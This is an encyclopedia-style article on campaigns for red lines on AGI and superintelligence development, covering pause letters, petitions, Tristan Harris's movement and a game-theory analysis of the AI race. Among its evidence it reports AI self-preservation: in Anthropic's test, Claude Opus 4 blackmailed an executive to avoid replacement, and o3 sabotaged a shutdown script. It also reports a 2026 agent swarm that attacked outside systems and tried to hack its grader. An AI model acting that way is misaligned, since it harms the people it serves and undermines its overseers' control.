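# Red lines on the development of artificial general intelligence, and the public campaigns for them

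## What red lines on AGI are and where the demand came from

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the expected benefit. Under most other technology rules, regulators weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, as they do with medicines and aircraft, and permit the risks if the trade-off seems fair. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profit groups that run a petition to governments called the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and politicians have asked for limits on building AI itself, before machines overtake people at nearly all mental tasks.

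Limits on AI differ in what they forbid. A use limit concerns what people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons. A behaviour limit concerns what an AI system does, whoever runs it, such as copying itself without approval. A capability limit forbids anyone from having a system that can do some dangerous thing, even if it never does it. A development limit covers an activity or input in building AI, such as a training run above a set size. A government can accept any number of use limits and keep building AI as fast as before. Limits on capability or development prevent certain systems from being built, and the argument over AGI is mostly about those limits.

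### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, such as writing, planning, programming and learning an unfamiliar job. There is no agreed test for it, so experts can disagree about whether a given model qualifies.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most of those tasks. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives roughly this as the usual meaning, though the bill it reports on also covers any AI capable of destroying humanity. In September 2026, however, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. An executive order then renamed AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*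 (2026). A US government document with superintelligence in its title may therefore be about AI of any kind.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model that year but is now far behind.

Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on two numbers. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its data well, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. People who draft limits like to use compute because a developer can calculate it before a training run starts, when nobody knows for certain what the finished model will be able to do.

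Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He called it the main reason AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer. If each round takes less time than the last, people have less and less time to check what they have made.

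### The danger

The most common fear is that people will lose control of an AI with human or superhuman ability and it will do catastrophic harm. Such concerns led to the founding of OpenAI in 2015, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Such harm would not require malice, only a system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and can resist correction. An AI that obeys perfectly is also dangerous, because its owner could gain decisive power over everyone else. OpenAI acknowledges this worry in *Built for broad benefit* and rejects concentrating power among a few companies, governments or individuals. People disagree about how large these dangers are. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei took the risks seriously but complained that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without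 the evidence to justify them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that the risk has no fixed probability because it depends on how companies build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Anyone who believes this has much less reason to want a ban than someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control such a system.

### Neighbouring demands

A pause stops an activity temporarily, with the expectation that it will resume, while a red line has no end date. The two can be similar in practice, because some proposed prohibitions include a lifting condition, which states what must be true before the ban ends. But work resumes after a six-month pause unless somebody extends it, whereas a prohibition with a lifting condition stays in force until somebody shows that the condition has been met.

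Pacing, which is weaker than either, means slowing frontier development without stopping it. Amodei, who popularized the term in September 2026, said it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align their models (to make them pursue what their makers intend) and to safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Pacing rules out no level of capability and only delays when each is reached. Amodei's November proposals for legislation include one item closer to a red line, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race it now wanted to slow.

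A safety test may show that a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, but this doesn't prevent further development unless somebody has decided beforehand which results require the developer to stop. Even then, the rule is often a condition for continuing rather than a red line. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a company can continue once it has built the safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework has the same form. Above a critical level of cyberattack capability, the company undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* count such frameworks as red lines that companies have begun to put into operation. On the stricter meaning they are not, since they set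 out what a developer must do before continuing.

Ordinary product regulation applies mainly to what companies sell. A maker assesses the risks, warns customers, fixes defects and pays for harm. This works well enough when the product does harm after it is sold. The people who want limits on AGI worry about dangers that could arise earlier, while a model is being trained or used inside the laboratory, perhaps to develop its successor. Amodei's plan partly addresses this, because the outside evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models.

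### From "pause" to "prohibit"

The demand reached a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. The letter, which now has more than 31,000 signatories, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but did not specify how to measure "more powerful". The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general, only the race to ever larger models that nobody could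 predict. As precedents for restraint they cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics.

No major laboratory followed the letter, and no government stepped in. Three years later, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because there was nothing useful to do with the time. He argued that the models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

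This is a fair point about laboratory research, but it is less convincing as an answer to the rest of the letter. The signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of compute, independent auditing and legal liability for harm. These measures take years to set up, and none of them required a dangerous model to experiment on.

On 30 May 2023, two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a single sentence saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and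 Amodei. Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement gave the fear of extinction a respectability it had lacked. It could attract those signatories partly because it committed them to no particular measure, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve larger training runs.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a more strongly worded statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. This changed both the duration of the proposed halt and its target, which had been set at the level of GPT-4. That was a poor place to draw a line, because the industry passed it within a couple of years, and by then a halt at that level would have meant withdrawing products that millions of people used. A ban on superintelligence is easier to support because it would not yet take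 anything away from anyone, but superintelligence is harder to define because it does not exist yet.

The demand is also now addressed directly to governments. In 2023 the signatories appealed to the laboratories first and to governments only as a fallback. Andrea Miotti heads ControlAI, one of the groups campaigning for the ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

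### The position in December 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and they work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident was one of two reasons he gave for changing his mind about the speed of AI development.

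Other company heads have moved in the same direction. By mid-September Altman had agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future* and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But the limits would evolve, and a developer could pass each threshold by showing sufficient safeguards, so they are gates rather than red lines. Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if sufficient safeguards prove hard to demonstrate, but the proposal leaves open both the exact threshold and how to pass the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*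 (2026). According to the same article, OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which no major laboratory was willing to do in 2023.

The limits already in force do not restrict AGI. The European Union's AI Act bans specific applications. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, sets binding rules on human rights and democracy for member states that join and is technology-neutral. In 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in Washington covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Görgen (2026) notes in *The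 AI "owners" are in and out of control* that it gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

No binding international limit on AGI or superintelligence exists. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and pressed for practical solutions. Trump repeated at the gathering his opposition to what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. On 2 December, Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, was still arguing for a global agreement whose limits, measurements and monitoring body had yet to be negotiated. Besides the statement on nuclear weapons, the United States and China have a plan for a hotline to report AI incidents.

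## Tristan Harris's campaign and its theory of change

There is no binding limit on AGI, and the people who want one have put much of their effort into changing what the public believes. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, is among the most prominent of them. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. Their theory is that companies and countries race towards AGI because each fears losing to the others, and that they could stop if everyone saw the danger and knew that everyone else saw it too.

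### From social media to AI

Harris began warning about the harms of social media in 2013 and became widely known through *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary. The Milken Institute says in a speaker's biography that the film reached more than 150 million people in 190 countries. Nate Hagens, who interviewed Harris for the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), puts the audience at over 100 million.

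In that interview Harris said that he and Raskin turned to AI in January 2023, when people inside the AI laboratories called them. The callers said that a large jump in capability was coming, by which they meant GPT-4, and that the race between companies was out of control. They wanted the two men to alert Washington and the public. Harris compared it to getting a call from the Robert Oppenheimers inside the Manhattan Project. He remembered asking why the people who had worked on AI safety for years did not have the problem under control.

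Harris and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in the field and turned what they learned into a talk, "The AI Dilemma". They gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco to their best-placed contacts, including national security officials, White House staff and journalists. So the campaign addressed institutions before the general public. The Center then moved its whole programme to AI.

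Harris treats social media and AI as one subject. He says a social media feed is a "baby AI" that only decides which posts people see and in what order, and that even this was enough to damage democracies and produce an anxious, depressed generation. He calls the feed misaligned because it was optimizing for something that was bad for society. The comparison helps introduce AI risk to people who have never thought about it, since most of them have used a feed. But researchers still dispute how much social media has harmed young people's mental health. The feeds also did roughly what their owners wanted, which was to keep people looking, whereas the fear about AGI is largely that it will do things its owners do not want. The analogy therefore supports Harris's worry about commercial incentives better than his worry about loss of control.

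### The film and the Human Movement

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and wanted to know what sort of world his child would live in. He interviewed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Harris and Raskin (Moore 2026, *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’ Sets September Netflix Release*). He also spoke to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and to Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who think such talk is a distraction.

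The Center used the release to launch what it calls the Human Movement. Its announcement, *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday*, summarizes the campaign's theory as "clarity creates agency". The Center asked supporters to take friends and family to the film, talk about it using a discussion guide, and sign up. In *Here’s Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, an episode of the Center's podcast, Harris and Raskin also told American listeners to question candidates before the midterm elections. Harris wanted politicians' phones to ring constantly with calls from voters about AI.

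Few people saw *The AI Doc* (2026) in a cinema. According to the box-office database The Numbers, it took $646,020 in 786 cinemas on its opening weekend and $1,271,825 in its first two weeks. Takings fell 61% on the second weekend. At $11 or $12 a ticket, that is a little over 100,000 people in two weeks, and about 70 per cinema over the three-day opening weekend.

Streaming made the film available to a much larger audience. It went first to Peacock and then, on 15 September, to Netflix in the United States for ten months. The Center wrote in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently, which is the number with access rather than the number who have watched. Harris's appearances with Oprah Winfrey and Bill Maher may well have reached more people than the cinema run did.

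### What the AI Roadmap asks for

Roher's film leaves open what should happen next, and the Center published its answer as *The AI Roadmap*. It has seven principles:

1. AI should be built safely and transparently.
2. AI companies owe a duty of care to the public.
3. AI design should center human well-being.
4. AI should not automate away meaningful work and human dignity.
5. AI innovation should not come at the expense of rights and freedom.
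6. AI should have internationally agreed limits.
7. AI power should be balanced in society.

For each principle, the Center proposes changes in norms, laws and product design, and it holds that each kind of change makes the others easier. For the duty of care, the norm is that AI is a product and its maker is responsible for the harm it does. Companies have resisted this, and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, argued in court that its chatbots' output was protected speech. The corresponding legal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley that would define AI as a product. The Center's policy staff expect that companies would design safer chatbots if they had to pay for harm.

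The sixth principle is the one that bears on AGI. The Center objects that countries compete for economic and military advantage and companies compete for markets, and that both say someone else will build AI if they don't. As a result, it says, there are no limits on when and how anyone should build or use AI. It argues that runaway development is in no nation's interest, because AI that escapes human control, or escalates a conflict faster than people can respond, would destabilise the countries that built it. It calls for international collaboration to calm the race and ensure "adequate safeguards".

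This is a case for having limits, but it doesn't specify them. The principle, as the Center summarises it, includes no threshold of compute or capability, no body to check compliance and no condition for lifting the limits. The Center's campaign page for *The AI Doc* adds that governments must coordinate "before those lines are crossed". The dangers the page lists are surveillance, manipulation and destabilisation with AI as the weapon, which limits on use would most naturally address. Harris's own red line, in the interview with Hagens, was that humanity must not lose control. To prevent that outcome, a regulator would still need to know which training runs or systems to forbid.

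Harris comes closest to a rule when he proposes a set of laws named after futures nobody wants. One is a "No HAL 9000 law", after the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to obey its crew. It would bar anyone from putting AI into sensitive infrastructure without being able to verify that people can control it. An inspector could apply this rule if there were a test for controllability. But it restricts only where AI is used, so a company could still build an uncontrollable system and keep it in the laboratory.

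### How the race could end

The argument starts from why developers race. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Raskin explained that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, makes better versions of itself, so whoever automates AI research first could gain a runaway lead, out-hack every enemy and dominate in weapons. A developer that believes this will fear coming second, even if it would prefer that nobody raced.

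Harris also talks of resignation, a "trance of inevitability" in which people do nothing because they think nothing can be done, and so help to bring about the future they fear. Raskin wants them to see change as extremely difficult rather than impossible, because then there is still something to do.

For Harris, the last step depends on everyone knowing that there is a problem and also knowing "that everyone else knows". Game theorists call this common knowledge. An engineer who is worried but thinks her colleagues are not will keep quiet. If they are all worried and all know it, they can act together. This may be why the Center cared so much about getting people into cinemas, since someone who watches the film alone on Netflix learns about AI but not what the neighbours think.

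Harris has also described how he imagines success. When Hagens asked him what was new, he joked that the Center had closed because it had solved everything. In the joke, American and Chinese researchers shared their evidence that AI would go rogue, which forced governments to develop red lines, and the two countries signed an agreement. He expects shared fear to lead to limits. In October 2026 he told Democracy Now!, in *The AI Doc* (2026), that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" is bigger than "the fear of me losing to you".

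### The race as a game

A small game shows how far that is true. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will do. With illustrative payoffs, each gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if B restrains itself and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it matches the first step of Harris's argument.

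Suppose also that if either developer races, both face a danger such as the loss of control over AI. Each has an expected loss of 3 from this danger, which could represent a 3% chance of losing 100.

| What happens | A's payoff without the danger | A's payoff with the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B restrains | 5 | 2 |
| A restrains, B races | 0 | −3 |
| Both race | 1 | −2 |

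A now does better to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2), but still does better to race if B races (−2 against −3). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both restraining or both racing, and is called an assurance game because each player needs assurance about the other. Harris's remark describes the change from the first game to the second quite well. For restraint to become the best reply to restraint, the shared loss has to be larger than the 2 points A would otherwise gain by racing while B restrains. Harris is right that the race changes at that point, but it does not necessarily end, since two frightened developers who distrust each other will both carry on.

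More fear does help, because it lowers the trust each side needs. If the shared loss is L, the payoffs imply that A should restrain when the probability that B will restrain is above 1/(L − 1). That probability must be above one in two for a loss of 3, one in four for a loss of 5, and one in ten for a loss of 11. The threshold never reaches zero, however large the loss, because if B is certain to race, the danger is there whatever A does, and A would give up a point for no added safety.

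That last result assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which Harris would probably dispute. He complains that competitors in the arms race put their effort into winning when they should be building guardrails, which would make two racers more dangerous than one. If the loss is 3 with one racer and 5 with two, A gets −4 by joining B in the race and −3 by staying out, so restraint is better whatever B does. Whether unilateral restraint makes sense therefore depends on how much safer the world is with one fewer developer racing.

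Other changes to the game weaken the theory. Suppose B is confident of controlling its AI and puts the shared loss at only 1. B then does better by racing, whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too. One confident developer is enough to keep everyone racing, so even the most optimistic developer has to be afraid for the race to stop. Restraint is also harder with more developers. Harris speaks of five or six leading AI companies. With six, each must count on the other five to hold back. If those five decide independently, each has to be about 87% likely to hold back for there to be an even chance that all of them do.

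The runaway lead Raskin describes is a reason to fear the race, but it also makes winning more valuable. A campaigner who tells governments that the first country to build self-improving AI will dominate the world is giving them a reason to build it. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 5, it is still worth 7 after a shared loss of 3. That is more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so both developers are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

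The record since 2023 fits the assurance game better than it fits the simplest version of Harris's theory. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the public statement that AI might cause extinction. Each then knew that the other two saw the danger, and that they knew he saw it too, but their companies raced for three more years. In autumn 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside computer systems, Amodei and Altman began to call for slower development, which suggests that fear had grown enough to matter, but both still wanted arrangements that would cover their rivals.

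In the game, a penalty would secure restraint. With a penalty of 2 for racing, racing alone brings 0 and racing together brings −4, so each side does better by holding back, whatever it expects the other to do. Harris similarly said on the Center's podcast that the campaign would ultimately need laws, because only laws can bind people who would lose out by holding back when others do not. Public pressure is then a way to get those laws, and a plausible one within a single country.

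No one can impose the penalty on countries, so their assurance has to come from being able to check on each other. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* cites the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation as threats that rivals have tackled together, and argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring strategic rivals into negotiations. Fear can do little more than that, and *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that the feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying.

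### Alarm, distraction and vagueness

Some people who share Harris's worries dislike the way he spreads them. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate economist at MIT who has warned about AI for years, argued that giving in to fear is the worst response, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*. Harris would say he agrees. He told Hagens that people who hear about the dangers feel overwhelmed and shut down, and that he wants them to look clearly and then choose something better. But much of the campaign appeals to feelings. After Harris listed some hopeful news on the podcast, Raskin asked listeners to notice what they felt in their bodies and hold on to it.

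This is not wrong in itself, and it is hard to think of a mass movement that did without it, but it becomes a problem when the feeling replaces a checkable claim. Harris told Hagens that the possible benefits of AI are infinite and that the risks are too. Taken literally, this gives no guidance, because nobody can weigh one infinity against another. His better argument, in the same interview, is that a cure for cancer would not stop a rogue AI, whereas a rogue AI could wipe out the benefit of the cure. That is a good reason to deal with irreversible dangers first, although it leaves out the possibility that AI will reduce some other catastrophic risk, such as a pandemic.

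Raskin also reduces the choice to whether a politician is "pro human" or "pro machine". Many people who want faster AI want it because they think it will save lives, and they will not see themselves as "pro machine". This matters more for the Center than for most campaigns, because its theory requires the most confident developers to change their minds.

Harris's statements about how AI systems behave are easier to test. He told Hagens that AIs were already blackmailing and deceiving people "when you put them in certain situations". That qualification is often dropped, as in the introduction to his November 2025 interview on *The Diary of a CEO*, reproduced by The Singju Post (2025), which refers only to AI systems that can blackmail humans. The best-known evidence is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study in which Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in invented workplaces.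 In one scenario, a model with access to a company's email discovered that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic reported that it had not seen such behavior in real use.

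On the podcast Harris also said that companies were building AIs that disobey commands and avoid being shut down. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, had found something like this in 2025. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not mention allowing the shutdown. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Only the second result shows the model disobeying a command.

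The behaviour Harris described did occur, but he made it sound more ordinary than it was. His defenders can answer that safety tests have to be artificial because they are meant to find faults before anyone is hurt. The events of 2026 have also helped his case. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, agents attacked real outside computer systems without researchers having scripted a scenario like the one about the cheating executive.

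Harris's timeline is more awkward for his case. The title of the November 2025 interview gave the world two years before everything changes and called for protest. As evidence that campaigns work, Harris cites restrictions on children's social media accounts and jury verdicts against Meta and Google, but by his own count those took 13 years. Camille Carlton, the Center's policy director, replies that people have understood the harms of AI far faster than those of social media. She may be right, but the verdicts came after the damage, and if Harris is right about loss of control, nobody will be able to sue afterwards.

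Critics have argued since at least the 2023 pause letter that talk of runaway AI draws attention away from present harms. Gebru and Bender replied to that letter by pointing to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power, which were already happening. This criticism is weak against the Center. Its staff worked on the lawsuits over the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who had become attached to chatbots, and Raskin testified in one of the social media trials. Most of the seven principles also address present harms.

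Present harms seem to have drawn attention away from AGI. The podcast episode that introduced the Roadmap covered four of the seven principles, but not the one on international limits. When the producer asked the two policy specialists which change should come first, Pete Furlong chose clear lines of accountability and Carlton chose rights and protections for people, both of which are sensible but would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

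The Human Movement is broader still. Harris and Raskin include in it a person who sets a phone to greyscale, a dance party where guests leave their phones at the door, and a passenger who puts the phone away to smile at a baby. They also include the customers who left OpenAI for Anthropic after a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That boycott may have rewarded a company for limiting how its AI is used, but moving money from one frontier developer to another does nothing to slow the race.

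This breadth has a reasonable defence. Raskin pictures a pair of scales with trillions of dollars of investment on one side, and thinks only something the size of humanity could balance it. A movement that large has to let people in for many different reasons, and few will have a view on training thresholds when they join. That makes it hard to unite the members behind a specific demand. A candidate could back child-safety rules and a ban on deepfakes, pass as pro-human, and then vote against every limit on training.

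The Center may be relying on others to make precise demands. It lists the Center for AI Safety as an ally, and Harris has endorsed a cross-party statement of principles published by the Future of Life Institute, whose demands on superintelligence are much more specific than his.

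## Petitions, coalitions and lobbying for a limit

Harris tries to change what the public believes and mostly leaves others to word the limit. Since 2025, several groups have written their own demands and used different methods to get them to people with power. Some collect signatures from famous people or form coalitions across the political left and right. Others brief legislators in private, recruit YouTube creators or protest outside company offices. Many people back more than one campaign, so adding up the campaigns' totals would count them more than once.

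### Famous signatures

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at a United Nations meeting. A research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, had organised it with the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. They wanted governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent signatories and 70 organisations. The call now has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, and more than 90 supporting organisations.

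The list of signatories suits an audience of diplomats. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons, and Csaba Kőrösi presided over the UN General Assembly. Several signatories are Chinese, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the AI developer Z.ai. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, also signed, although a strict limit would bind their own employers.

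They could sign partly because the organisers endorse no specific red line, leaving the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues" and offering only examples. Most of the examples concern how people use or release AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or letting it pose as a human. Two would restrict what developers build, by prohibiting AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation and AI that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it. Governments could adopt all the other examples without slowing the race to AGI.

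The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, deals only with the race to build superintelligence. It proposes a ban that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports building it. The public could therefore refuse superintelligence even if every scientist thought it safe. The text leaves open who would judge whether these conditions had been met, which scientists would count, and how much dissent a consensus would allow. It also leaves open whether public support would be measured by a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and which countries' publics would have to agree, since a superintelligence built in one country could harm people in all of them.

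The statement has 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as the 2023 pause letter. Ekō, an online campaigning group, collected 5,000 of them. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including religious leaders, politicians of left and right, and five Nobel laureates. The Future of Life Institute quoted Prince Harry, among others, at the launch. The organisers said they aimed to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The statement uses the mechanism that Harris relies on, starting with prominent people.

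A Semafor reporter thought that appeals like the Global Call increasingly felt like "experts screaming into the void", and doubted that the United States and China would slow down to enact red lines. Neither country has done so. But a petition can matter without directly persuading a government, because other campaigners cite its signatories. ControlAI's website opens with what top experts believe about extinction, and Team Human's creators point their viewers to the superintelligence statement.

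### An alliance of left and right

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is the cross-party statement that Harris endorsed. According to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), conservative, progressive, labour and religious groups wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Seven of its 33 principles, under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", contain its limits on development. They would prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met, and require powerful systems to have an off-switch. They would also ban designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. If it is not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, independent reviewers would examine it before development and could forbid it.

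*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) takes its superintelligence clause almost word for word from the October statement, but requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "can be done safely" rather than that it "will be". The new condition is easier to meet, because a company in a hurry might not use a safe method even if one exists. The drafters may not have meant to change the meaning, but a court would have to interpret the wording if the clause became law.

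The signatories would agree on little else. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. They all object to what they call a race to replace people as workers, carers and companions, and each can find something to support in the other 26 principles, including some on children, faith, jobs, privacy or monopolies. A union that signs mainly to protect jobs also supports a ban on superintelligence by signing.

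This makes it hard to tell how firmly any one signatory supports the ban. Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration. The list of organisations is also less impressive than its length suggests, because it repeats several names and includes a photography business and a travel website.

The Future of Life Institute also ran an advertising campaign aimed at voters, called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. According to Hardin, the campaign started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which had Senate elections in November 2026.

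On 15 September 2026 the institute hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which drew several hundred people (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). The speakers included Bannon, Senator Bernie Sanders and the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, whose appearance had been announced the day before (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Representative Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the US bill to ban superintelligence, called for an end to the AI arms race (Common Dreams, 2026, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*). The Assembly urged policymakers to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control", in the words of Combs (2026, *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?*).

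Sanders and Bannon disagreed about how to achieve a limit. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress was too slow and wanted executive action, and he wanted the United States to cut China off from American chips. If the United States did both, a shortage of chips could give China a reason to negotiate, but China could as easily read the cut-off as an attempt to win the race, which would give it less reason to trust the treaty. Bannon's plan also depended on Trump, who, as Combs reported, was dismissing the fears as a hoax.

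The alliance may still have had some effect on Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly, Stan reported, though the timing could be a coincidence.

A similarly named body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, started on the day of the Assembly. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced it as a group of more than 50 organisations. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute. The coalition plans to coordinate policy, work with countries other than the United States and China, and design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". None of its five workstreams is devoted to limiting development. A politician can now adopt the label "pro-human" without choosing between banning superintelligence and building better AI, because it is used for both.

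### Briefing legislators

ControlAI lobbies legislators directly and wants governments to prohibit anyone, anywhere, from developing superintelligence. Its *Superintelligent AI* defines the term as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", whereas the usual test is whether an AI outperforms people at cognitive tasks. It is unclear whether ControlAI's definition would cover an AI that could outthink everyone but was confined to a data centre with no power over anything.

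ControlAI explains the danger to lawmakers, most of whom, it says, have never heard of superintelligence, and then asks for their public support. It also helps members of the public write to their representatives. Since November 2024 it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany, as well as the British prime minister's office. More than 125 British lawmakers back its campaign.

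ControlAI's Canadian work shows how much one lobbyist can do. A former safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's research group began there in July 2025 and has since given more than 200 briefings. Writing as Ishual (2026) in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, he counted more than 135 lawmakers whom he had personally briefed for at least half an hour. That is nearly a third of the roughly 430 members of Canada's two houses of parliament. More than 40 lawmakers now publicly support ControlAI's statement. If he briefed all of them, about three in ten of the lawmakers he met now support it. Those who agreed to meet him were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues, so he may find the remaining two-thirds harder to persuade.

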